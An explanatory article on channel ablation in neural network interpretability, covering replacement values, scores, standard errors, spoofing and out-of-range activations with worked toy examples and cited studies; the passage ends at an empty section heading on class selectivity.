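# Channel ablation in neural networks and the statistics of its effects

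## What a channel ablation experiment does

Channel ablation is a method for finding out what the parts of a trained neural network do. A researcher overwrites one part's activation (the numbers it passes on) while the network processes an input, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and measures how the output changes. The method is used in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network between input and output. The experiment takes a few lines of code, but interpreting the result is harder because it depends on the replacement value, the score used to measure the change, and the number of independent trials.

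### Channels and the forward pass

A neural network is a chain of layers that each turn one array of numbers into another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the chain as a recursion in which the input is $a^{(0)} = x$, layer $l$ computes $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, and the last layer's array is the output. A forward pass is one run through the chain. Training sets the weights inside each $f^{(l)}$, and they stay fixed during the pass.

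In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. Each filter slides over the layer's input and computes one number at every position, which is high where the local patch matches the filter's weights. The resulting grid of numbers is called a feature map, or channel. For example, a layer with 64 filters that outputs 32 by 32 grids has 64 channels of 1,024 numbers each. Ablating a channel normally means overwriting its whole grid.

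Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens and carry a vector of numbers for each token position. A channel here is one coordinate of such a vector. It matters which vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the MLP block, a small network that every transformer layer applies to each position separately, as

$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

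where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate by itself. A rotation of the coordinates at that point would change what the block computes, so the individual coordinates are natural units to study. The residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output, contains no operation of this kind. A feature can lie along any direction in it, and a single coordinate may be an arbitrary slice through several features. Ablating that coordinate is still a well-defined experiment, but there is less reason to expect an interpretable result.

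### One experiment, step by step

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, ran about the simplest version there is. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with 784 inputs (one per pixel), hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and ten outputs. It has no convolutions, so each unit holds a single number where a convolutional channel would hold a grid. The procedure is otherwise the same:

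1. Run the intact network on the 10,000 test images and record the score. It classified 94.6% correctly.
2. Silence one unit. Meyes and colleagues set all its incoming weights to zero, which in a network without bias terms holds its activation at zero on every image.
3. Run the later layers with their usual weights on the altered activations.
4. Score the output on the same 10,000 images and compare.

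Silencing unit 12 of the first hidden layer reduced accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while silencing unit 6 reduced it by 1.4. Many later experiments leave the weights unchanged and overwrite the activation during the forward pass with zero, an average, or a value from another input. The choice of replacement value can change the result considerably.

The ablation effect is the score of the intact network minus the score of the ablated network, on the same trials. For a channel $c$, a replacement value $v$, a score $M$ and trials $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

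$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[M\big(f(x_i)\big) - M\big(f_{c \leftarrow v}(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

If a higher score is better, a positive effect means that the network did worse without the channel's normal activation. Effects can also be negative. Silencing unit 3 lowered the digit network's overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised its accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. An average effect near zero can therefore come from a channel whose ablation makes some correct answers wrong and about as many wrong answers correct.

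### Why overwriting supports a causal claim

Suppose a channel in an image classifier takes high values on pictures of dogs and low values on everything else. The network may still not use that channel to recognise dogs. Earlier layers may have detected the dog and sent the result to several channels, and the later layers may depend on one of the others. The channel's activation and the network's answer would then correlate because they share a cause. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem with refusal in language models. Activations at one layer can predict accurately whether the model will refuse a request, even though some other concept, encoded in earlier layers, drives both the activations and the refusal.

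Overwriting the channel separates these cases. The input stays the same, and so does everything the network computes before the channel or alongside it, so any difference in the output must have come through the channel. If the later layers don't use the channel, the effect is exactly zero. Joshi and colleagues distinguish observing an activation from setting it, using notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. $p(y \mid h)$ is the distribution of outputs among cases where the activation happened to equal $h$, and $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ is the distribution when an experimenter sets it to $\tilde h$. Evidence about the first distribution is not generally enough to determine the second.

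An ablation supports only a narrow causal claim, that setting a given channel to a given value changes a given score by a measured amount on the inputs tested. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues allow the conclusion that intervening on the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

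Neuroscientists have long used the same reasoning in lesion studies. They damage a region of the brain, or examine a patient with damage there, and if an ability suffers, they infer that the region contributes to it. Meyes and colleagues cite an experiment on cats in which removing one group of neurons in the visual cortex revealed their role in the development of ocular dominance, the tendency of visual cells to respond more to one eye. A network is much easier to experiment on than a brain because a researcher can silence exactly one component, undo the damage, and present the identical input again, none of which a surgeon can do.

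Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, turn the lesion idea into a formal model with three variables. $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the output, and $Z$ is a binary switch, 0 for intact and 1 for ablated. Both $X$ and $Z$ point to $Y$, which follows the rule

$$Y = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } z = 0,\\ A(x) & \text{if } z = 1,\end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the intact network and $A$ is the degraded behaviour that the hypothesis predicts. (The full version applies $A$ only to the inputs for which the hypothesis predicts degradation, and leaves the rest unchanged.) The ablation confirms the hypothesis when the real network, with the component overwritten, behaves as $A$.

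The switch counts as 0 whenever the component holds the value the input would have given it anyway. Many channels are zero on a large share of inputs, and zero ablation changes nothing on those inputs. The average effect therefore depends partly on how often the test set activates the channel. The model also has no variable for what the channel encodes on a given input, since $Z$ records only whether the component is intact. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies can determine whether a network uses a concept but cannot characterise how.

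### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Researchers usually want to conclude more than that the score fell, and they can make three different claims. Barez and colleagues give a formula for each, where $S$ is a set of components and $B$ is a behaviour.

Necessity is the fraction of performance that disappears when the researcher ablates $S$:

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean score with } S \text{ ablated}}{\text{mean score of the intact network}}.$$

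For unit 12 of the digit network, this is 44.5 / 94.6, or about 0.47. This is a weaker sense of necessity than the one in logic, which admits no exceptions, because it is a matter of degree and holds for one replacement value and one set of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that a component whose loss destroys a behaviour on one distribution of inputs may have a substitute on another.

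A sufficiency test instead ablates everything *outside* $S$ and measures what fraction of the score remains. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a network trained on protein sequences, tested its proposed mechanism by zeroing every component except the chosen few. This test is harsh because most of the network then runs on artificial values, so a failure may reflect that damage more than any shortcoming of the chosen components.

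Other researchers use "sufficiency" for a different experiment, in which they turn a component up and see whether the behaviour appears. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested both necessity and sufficiency on a convolutional classifier with 224 filters and ten image classes. To test necessity, they zeroed the eight filters most associated with a class. Accuracy on that class fell from 100% to 61.7%, compared with a drop of 3.6 points for eight random filters. (The intact network scored 100% because they kept only images it classified correctly, so ablation could not raise accuracy.) To test sufficiency, they multiplied the activations of eight filters associated with a target class by 30, 50 or 70 while the network processed an image of another class. The prediction switched to the target class in 76.3% of 270 trials,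 compared with 6.7% for random filters. The comparison with random filters is convincing, but a filter at fifty times its normal activation is far from anything an ordinary image produces. The result therefore shows that these filters *can* push the network to an answer, but is weaker evidence that they normally do.

Neither property implies the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some systems of two or more components, restoring any single component is enough to flip the output, but ablating any single one does not flip it. Because the components back each other up, an experimenter who only ablates would call each of them dispensable.

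Specificity measures how far the damage is confined to the behaviour under study. In Barez and colleagues' formula, it is the size of the effect on $B$ divided by the summed sizes of the effects on $B$ and a set of control behaviours. If an ablation hurts five behaviours equally, the specificity for each is 0.2, so the figure means little without the number of controls. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, hold the task fixed and vary the components. They take the accuracy a language model loses on a task when they ablate the components selected for it, and subtract the average loss on the same task when they ablate components selected for other tasks. For sets of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions) and whole MLP blocks, the gap was 0.7 points with one selection method and 5.4 with another. The selected components mattered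 for most of the tasks, but they mattered almost as much for tasks they had not been selected for, which a test of necessity alone would not have shown.

### Scores

All these quantities depend on the properties of the score $M$. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the easiest to interpret but the least sensitive, because it changes only when the network's top answer changes. Loss is the quantity that training minimises. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. Lower loss is better, so the intact network's loss must be subtracted from the ablated network's loss for a positive effect to mean harm. The logit difference is the network's raw output for the correct answer, before conversion to a probability, minus its raw output for a chosen wrong answer.

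Suppose an ablation lowers a two-class classifier's probability for the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6. Loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51 and the logit difference falls from 2.20 to 0.41, but accuracy does not change, so an experimenter who measured only accuracy would report no effect on this trial.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, also list the KL divergence, which measures how far the output distribution has moved. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the ablation improved or worsened performance.

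For an agent, a network that chooses actions in a game or maze, the natural score is the solve rate, the share of episodes in which it reaches the goal within a step limit. The channel stays ablated at every step. Changing one early action changes the observations that follow and therefore the later actions, so a tiny change in a single forward pass can determine whether the agent reaches the goal.

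### Standard errors, p-values and where the noise comes from

In an invented example, an intact agent solves 160 of 200 mazes, and with one channel ablated it solves 144. The ablated agent fails 24 mazes that the intact agent solved and solves 8 that the intact agent failed, so the ablation lowers the success rate by 16/200, or 8 percentage points.

The standard error measures how much that figure would typically vary if the researcher repeated the experiment on fresh sets of 200 mazes. For an average over independent trials, it is the standard deviation of the per-trial differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$, here about 2.8 points. Halving it requires four times as many trials.

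A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions. With this many trials, it is roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, or 2.6 to 13.4 points. Had the researcher run the two agents on different sets of mazes, the standard error would have been about 4.2 points and the interval would have included zero. The effect is defined using the same trials for both agents because a hard maze is hard for both, and the subtraction removes most of that shared difficulty.

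The null hypothesis is that the effect of interest does not exist, which here means that the ablation is as likely to repair a maze as to break one. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. In that case, a split of 24 to 8 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur about 0.7% of the time, so $p \approx 0.007$. The p-value is *not* the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Meyes and colleagues make this mistake when they describe a p-value as the likelihood that two distributions are the same.

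A forward pass is deterministic, so the same weights and input give the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. If the researcher cares only about those 200 inputs, zero ablation gives the exact effect and there is nothing to estimate. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question, from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it from data. But the estimand is nearly always an average over some wider population, and each thing the researcher samples from that population adds noise.

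The choice of inputs adds noise to the measured effect of an ablation. Li and Subramani scored each ablation on 200 held-out inputs per task, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points from the choice of inputs alone. Agents that sample their actions from the network's output probabilities add more noise, because the same agent can solve a maze on one attempt and fail it on the next. Always taking the most probable action removes that noise but tests a slightly different agent. If the replacement value comes from another, randomly chosen input, that choice adds noise too.

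The last source is training. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights produce different networks, and channel 12 of one may have nothing in common with channel 12 of the other. Barez and colleagues therefore ask for findings that hold across random seeds. Testing one agent on more mazes, even for 10,000 episodes, can measure the effect in that agent very precisely, but not how the effect varies between training runs. Even within one agent, the standard error formula assumes independent trials, and 200 episodes on ten mazes are not independent because many of them share a maze.

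## The value that replaces the channel

Ablating a channel means replacing its normal activation with another value, because the next layer needs a number to multiply by its weights. The network processes that value like any other activation, even if it is zero. Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. A measured effect therefore combines the loss of what the channel carried with the consequences of the replacement value.

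### The five replacements

Let $a_c(x)$ be the activation of channel $c$ on input $x$. Let $f$ be the intact network and $f_{c \leftarrow v}$ the same network with the activation of channel $c$ replaced by $v$. Let $X$ and $X'$ be independent draws from the population of inputs $\mathcal{D}$.

| Ablation | Value written into channel $c$ on input $x$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[a_c(X')]$ |
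| Resample | $a_c(X')$, with a new draw of $X'$ for each trial |
| Counterfactual | $a_c(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a matched input that differs from $x$ only in the feature under study |
| Optimal | the constant $v^*$ that minimises $\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_{c \leftarrow v}(X), f(X)\big)$ |

These definitions follow *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which introduced the last one. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated network's output is from the intact network's output, not from the correct answer. No formula gives the best constant directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure also used to train networks.

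Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all replace a channel's value with one that contains no information about the current input. Li and Janson call these total ablations. Counterfactual ablation is only partial, because it takes the replacement value from a similar prompt. For example, the language model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". A counterfactual prompt changes the names and keeps the other words, so the replacement value still contains all the information the two prompts share.

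Mean ablation also leaves something in place. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits an activation into its average and its departure from the average:

$$a_c(x) = \mu_c + \delta_c(x).$$

Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_c(x)$. The value of $\mu_c$ depends on which inputs are averaged. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across those inputs and preserve the information that is constant. If a researcher averages a channel over photographs of dogs, the replacement still contains the information that the image shows a dog. Averaging over the whole test set removes most of that information. The number of inputs also matters, because an average over four images still resembles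 those four.

### One mean per channel or one per grid position

For a convolutional channel, $a_c(x)$ is a grid with entries $a_{c,ij}(x)$, and "the mean" could be either of two things:

$$m_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\big[a_{c,ij}(X')\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad m_{c,ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[a_{c,ij}(X')\big],$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid. The version on the left is one number for the whole channel. The version on the right is an average map with its own value at each position.

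Suppose a channel responds to sky, and its activation averages 2 over the top half of the grid and 0 over the bottom half. Replacing the channel with its single mean sets every position to 1, which gives a weak sky signal on the ground. Replacing it with the average map sets the top half to 2 and the bottom half to 0, so the later layers still receive the usual layout and lose only how this image differs from it. The average map is closer to a normal activation, but it can hide an effect of the ablation. If the object of interest is near the centre of almost every image, the map still peaks there, and the ablated network may still locate the object correctly.

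Another option is to replace every value in the channel's grid with the grid's average for that image. This removes information about where the channel responded but keeps how strongly it responded to the image overall. Because the replacement still depends on the input, the ablation is partial and tests only the effect of removing the spatial information.

### Two channels that change places

A small invented network shows how much can depend on the choice. Two channels feed one ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

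$$y = \max(0,\; a_1 + a_2 - 8).$$

Channel 1 takes the value 9 or 11 and channel 2 takes the value 0 or 4, with all four combinations equally common. The means are 10 and 2.

| $a_1, a_2$ | Intact output | Channel 1 set to 0 | Channel 2 set to 0 | Channel 1 set to 10 | Channel 2 set to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 9, 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 11, 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
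| 11, 4 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Average change in output | | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Channel 1 looks twice as important as channel 2 under zero ablation, but half as important under mean ablation. Channel 1 is high on every input, which keeps the ReLU unit on. Zeroing the channel switches the unit off, which also blocks channel 2. Mean ablation keeps the channel's average level and removes only the variation around it, which is 1 in either direction for channel 1 and 2 for channel 2.

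Both rankings are calculated correctly. Channel 1 matters more for keeping the unit in its working range, and channel 2 matters more for distinguishing inputs. A researcher who zeroed each channel and reported that channel 1 "carries more information" would therefore be wrong.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information about $x$ that the later layers would have used. Spoofing is the insertion of false information. A spoofed value can lead the later layers to process $x$ as if it were a different input. It can also conflict with what the remaining channels carry, and the combination may produce activations that never occurred in training, so the network was never trained to respond to them sensibly.

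If a channel responds to dogs' ears, and a researcher replaces its value on a photograph of a cat with its value from a photograph of a dog, the later layers receive signals for both a dog's ears and a cat's whiskers. Zeroing a channel can also spoof the later layers, because zero in a ReLU channel normally means that the filter found no match. Zeroing this channel on a photograph of a dog therefore gives them the false information that there are no dog's ears.

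Li and Janson want to measure a channel's importance by the damage that deletion alone causes. Every total ablation deletes everything the channel carried about the current input, so any difference in damage between two total ablations must come from what they inserted. The total ablation that does the least damage is therefore the closest to pure deletion.

Optimal ablation does the least damage of all these methods. To prove this, let $g(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(f_{c \leftarrow v}(X), f(X))$ be the average loss when the researcher sets the channel to the constant $v$. The intact network has zero loss against itself, so $g(v)$ is also the loss gap, the rise in loss that the ablation causes.

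1. By definition, $v^*$ minimises $g$, so $g(v^*) \le g(v)$ for every constant $v$. Zero and the mean are constants.
2. Now let the replacement $V$ be random but independent of the input, as in resample ablation. Collect all the trials on which $V$ happened to take some value $v$. Since $V$ has nothing to do with the input, these trials are an ordinary sample of inputs, and their average loss is $g(v)$.
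3. The average loss over all trials is therefore the average of $g(V)$ over the draws of $V$.
4. No value of $g$ is lower than $g(v^*)$, so an average of such values cannot be lower either.

Step 2 fails for counterfactual ablation because the replacement depends on the input, so the guarantee doesn't cover that method. The guarantee also applies to the loss, not accuracy, and to the true minimum, which gradient descent on a finite sample only approximates. A constant fitted to one set of inputs will look slightly too good on that set, so the gap should be measured on inputs not used for fitting.

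The proof needs one more condition for feature maps, because it compares $v^*$ only with values that the search could have chosen. If the researcher searches for the best single number for each channel, the search excludes the average map, which may do less damage than the "optimal" number.

### How much of the damage is spoofing

Li and Janson measured the loss gaps of the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on prompts like the one about Mary and John. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names with different, randomly chosen names.

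| Replacement | Rank correlation with the counterfactual gaps | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation does nine times as much damage as the best constant, although neither value contains any information about the prompt. By the argument above, about 89% of the zero gap comes from the zero itself and not from lost information. Zero ablation also ranks the components differently from the counterfactual method. The rank correlation between the two is only 0.590, where 1 would mean the same order.

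The correlations are weaker evidence than the shares because they are measured against counterfactual ablation, which is not a ground truth for importance. Li and Janson use it as the reference because they consider it the best of the earlier methods at avoiding conflicts with the rest of the prompt. The measurements also cover only one task in one language model. Convolutional channels could give quite different shares, particularly where a ReLU makes zero a common activation.

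Resampling did more damage than the mean, and part of this needs no unfamiliar activations to explain it. If the output depends linearly on the channel and the loss is squared error, mean ablation costs an amount proportional to the channel's variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a_c(X) - \mu_c)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(a_c), \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(a_c(X) - a_c(X'))^2\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(a_c).$$

In the linear case, resampling does exactly twice as much damage as substituting the mean, because the replacement varies as well as the original. In GPT-2 small, the median component's gap was 3.0 times the optimal gap under the mean and 5.6 times under resampling, which is not far from double. But the linear case can't fully explain these results, because there the mean is the optimal constant, so its gap would equal the optimal gap rather than be three times as large.

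### The dispute over zero and mean in image classifiers

Researchers studying image networks had faced the same problem earlier and got conflicting results. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained 11-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They ablated increasing numbers of feature maps, replacing each map's values either with zero or with the map's mean at each grid position. Ablation to zero did significantly less damage, so they used zero in the rest of their work.

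This result is surprising if one expects the mean to do less damage. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, could not reproduce it in general. They worked with fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and averaged most of their results over 50 networks per setting. Which value did less damage depended on the activation function, the regularisation (measures during training that discourage overfitting) and the order in which they ablated the neurons. In ReLU networks trained with dropout on images of digits and clothing, zero was better, by a wide margin in the second layer. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, the mean was sometimes better. None of these networks had convolutions, so the study limits how far the earlier finding generalises but does not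 show that it was wrong for the networks Morcos and colleagues tested.

Amjad and colleagues also make an observation that explains why neither value wins everywhere. Writing a constant into a unit has the same effect as removing the unit and changing the biases of the next layer, the fixed numbers that each unit there adds to its weighted input. If $w_k$ is the weight from the ablated unit to unit $k$ of the next layer, the new bias is

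$$b_k' = b_k + w_k v.$$

Zero leaves the biases as they are, and the mean shifts them by the unit's average contribution. Which shift suits the next layer better depends on its weights and on how often its own units are near their thresholds. (In a convolutional layer one constant per channel shifts the bias equally across the grid, except near edges padded with zeros. An average map shifts it by a different amount at each position.)

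Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, so the later layers learn to work with zeros. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation measures deletion accurately in such a network. They warn that dropout also encourages the network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes each one look less important and makes it harder to interpret.

ReLU may also explain the CIFAR-10 result. A ReLU channel often outputs zeros, but its average map is slightly positive almost everywhere, a pattern that a single image probably never produces. Morcos and colleagues did not test this explanation.

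The equation for the biases also suggests an objection to optimal ablation, which is that its fitted constants could compensate for some of the damage. With one ablated channel, only a single number is fitted, so there is little room for this. But Li and Janson also apply the method to circuits, small sets of connections that are supposed to perform a task alone, and fit a constant for every component with an ablated connection. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the names task, they reached a loss 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. They take this as a sign that earlier methods exaggerated the damage, but some of the improvement could come from constants that repair the network a little, and the comparison can't separate the two.

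### Activations outside the normal range

The main hazard in choosing a replacement value is that it may put the network in an unfamiliar state, because the resulting damage looks the same as damage from missing information. Part of this hazard is easy to check with a histogram of the channel's activations. If they lie between 9 and 11 on every test input, as in the toy network, zero is clearly abnormal. Morcos and colleagues expected performance to suffer drastically when a channel is set to a value that is very unlikely for it.

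The *combination* of channels is harder to check, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show with a geometric argument in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal values of two channels fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. One input gives the activations $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. If a researcher takes the first channel from the first input and keeps the second channel of the second input, the result is $(r, r)$. Each value is normal by itself, but the point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough such swaps must produce a point outside the region of normal values unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the channel axes. In such a box, any value of one channel can occur with any value of the other.

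Real channels are far from independent. Li and Janson note that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely, so nearly any intervention produces a combination of values that the network would never produce on its own. If that alone invalidated an experiment, almost no ablation would be valid.

Grant and colleagues therefore ask what the later layers do with the abnormal part. If the next layer's weights cancel it, it is harmless to a claim about the output. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs but influences the output under the intervention. They construct a circuit with four inputs and three ReLU units, whose summed output $s$ indicates class A when it is positive. The third unit computes

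$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

and it outputs zero on all the normal activations of both classes. To turn class B into class A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes to the class B activation $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and gets $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The third unit now outputs 0.5 and the other two output zero. The decision flips as predicted, but it flips through a unit that no normal input ever activates.

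Using a mean can go wrong in the same circuit, because the average of two activations that indicate class A does not indicate class A. The two normal class A activations are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, with scores of 0.25 and 0.5. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. All three units output zero for this average, so its score is zero, the same as class B's.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether an altered activation's distance from normal ones reveals that an intervention produced the intended answer through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that stay inactive on every test prompt, so they knew which interventions worked through them. They scored each distance measure by the chance that it places a random wrong-mechanism case farther from normal activations than a random genuine one, where guessing gives 0.5.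 On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism cases tended to lie closer to normal activations. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on any task.

Liu and Chen use another check, in which they hold each downstream neuron within the range it shows on normal runs with the same output and measure how much of the decision disappears. This check scored at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their ranges, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of their values was abnormal.

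They also applied the test to models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes of one specially restricted method depended on such neurons in a grammar task. The problem therefore seems rare for ordinary interventions in some models, at least in the form this test can detect. All of these experiments tried to produce a particular answer, whereas an ablation usually destroys one, but the same check can be used for ablations. If holding later neurons within their normal ranges removes most of an ablation's damage, the unfamiliar state probably caused it.

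### The case for resampling

Resample ablation replaces a channel's activation with a value the channel takes on another input, whereas a constant may be a value it never takes. Causal scrubbing relies on resample ablation. As Miller and colleagues describe the procedure, the researcher swaps in activations from other inputs that should leave the output unchanged if a hypothesis about the network is right.

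Zero and the mean can both lie outside the range of values that a group of channels normally takes together. If those values form a ring, for example, the mean lies in the empty middle, and zero can lie anywhere. Training did not determine how the network should behave at either point.

Arbitrary behaviour can push the score in either direction. For example, a network that predicts house prices might have a channel whose normal values all lead to the same predictions. If the channel is set to its mean, which never occurs normally, the later layers might happen to add £10,000 to each prediction. Mean ablation would then improve the score on houses that the network undervalues and worsen it on houses that it overvalues. Resampling would give an effect of zero in both cases, which is correct for a channel whose variation doesn't affect the predictions.

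Finally, replacing a channel with a constant removes variation that the network may use. For example, a network may have a backup component that takes over when a channel is inactive. Zero ablation triggers the backup, so the score barely changes and the channel looks unimportant. Resampling supplies values that are wrong for the input but typical of the channel, so the backup stays off and the score falls.

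The first two arguments are good reasons to distrust an unchecked constant, but they don't make resampling safe. Resampling performs the swap that Grant and colleagues analyse, which keeps each channel's own values normal but can still produce combinations of channel values that never occur.

The third argument exposes a disagreement about what "important" means. A supporter of resampling calls a channel important if the later layers normally act on it, and so reads the fall in the backup example as true importance that zero ablation missed. Li and Janson would count any damage beyond that of the best constant as spoofing, because for them a channel is important only if the network could not perform well without it. In the backup example, the later layers normally act on the channel, but the network can perform well without it.

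### A score that fell to zero

Miller and colleagues found the most extreme example in a circuit that Neel Nanda and colleagues had identified in the language model Pythia 2.8B. The model completes prompts about famous athletes with football, baseball or basketball. To test the circuit, Miller and colleagues ablated everything outside it and counted how often the correct sport scored highest of the three. It did so 0% of the time under what they call resample ablation, and far more often under mean ablation.

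Guessing at random among three sports would give 33% accuracy, and mean-ablating the whole model gave roughly that. A network that knew nothing about the athlete would still be right a third of the time, so the score of 0% must have come from inserted information. The replacement activations always came from a matched prompt about an athlete who played a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer every time.

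This is counterfactual ablation, as defined in the table above. If the researchers had drawn the other athlete at random, with the three sports equally common, a third of the replacements would have played the correct sport. Much of the literature uses the same name for both procedures, but here the choice between them could change the result by about 33 percentage points. Miller and colleagues add that their result does not refute the original claim, since Nanda and colleagues wanted to find where the model recalls the fact and had not claimed to find the full circuit.

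They conclude more broadly that the replacement value helps to define the task. Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a small transformer, provides a cleaner example. In one such transformer, one connection carries only the position of each token in the sequence. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection appears unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, and the connection becomes essential. Which connections the program needs therefore depends on the replacement value, even though the program is completely known.

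### Which question calls for which value

Zero ablation measures the effect of switching a channel off. It is the right test before pruning, where an engineer deletes channels to make a network smaller, if the next layer's biases will stay the same. If the biases can change too, replacing the channel with the optimal constant gives a better forecast. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test and treats a large effect only as evidence that a group of heads is necessary under complete removal.

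To test whether later layers use the differences in a channel's activation between inputs, a researcher should replace the activation with its mean or a resampled value, because both keep the channel's constant level. The mean adds no random noise and needs only one run per input. Resampling uses only values that occur, but it needs several draws per input for a stable average. For a feature map, the mean should be computed separately at each grid position, unless the researcher is also testing the effect of the map's usual spatial layout.

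Counterfactual ablation is useful for testing whether a channel carries a particular feature, such as the position of the goal in a maze. The researcher moves the goal without changing the walls, then copies the channel's activation from the altered maze into the network's run on the original. A fall in the score shows that the channel carried something that changed with the goal. The method needs matched inputs, which are easy to make for mazes and sentence templates but hard for ordinary photographs.

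Optimal ablation is suited to measuring how much performance the network loses without any information from the channel. It requires fitting the replacement value, using separate inputs for the final measurement, and searching over whole maps if the method is compared with replacement by an average map.

Repeating the ablation with a second replacement value takes little extra work and shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of value. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the same MLP block of GPT-2 small ranked first of 24 groups of components for factual recall under zero, mean and swapped activations, although the sizes of the effects differed. The ranking can change, as it does in the two-channel toy network. A channel that has a large effect when replaced by zero but a small one when replaced by its mean matters mostly for its constant level.

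## What single-channel ablation showed in image classifiers

Many channels in a trained image classifier respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as beds or snow. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups ablated channels in convolutional classifiers to test whether the network needs such a channel to recognise that thing. Their conclusions seemed to conflict. Much of the conflict arose because some groups averaged the damage over all classes, while others measured it for each class separately.

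### Ablation in random order

A network generalises if it performs well on inputs it did not see in training, but it can also memorise the label of each training image without learning anything that applies to new ones. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues expected a memorising network to use more of its capacity than a generalising one, so that removing a random channel would be more likely to hurt its performance.

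The researchers tested a fully connected network on MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To force some networks to memorise, they shuffled a fraction of the training labels. They then zeroed more and more units, in ten different random orders, and recorded how training accuracy fell. In the two convolutional networks, they ablated only feature maps in the last three layers. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer ablations than networks trained on true labels.

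Shuffled labels are artificial, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on the unaltered CIFAR-10 labels. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst, and across all 200, networks that lost accuracy quickly under ablation tended to generalise poorly. But they had varied the learning rate (the size of the training steps) to get networks of different quality, and it may have affected both robustness and generalisation. The comparison between networks therefore shows only a correlation, even though each ablation is an intervention.

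### The class selectivity index

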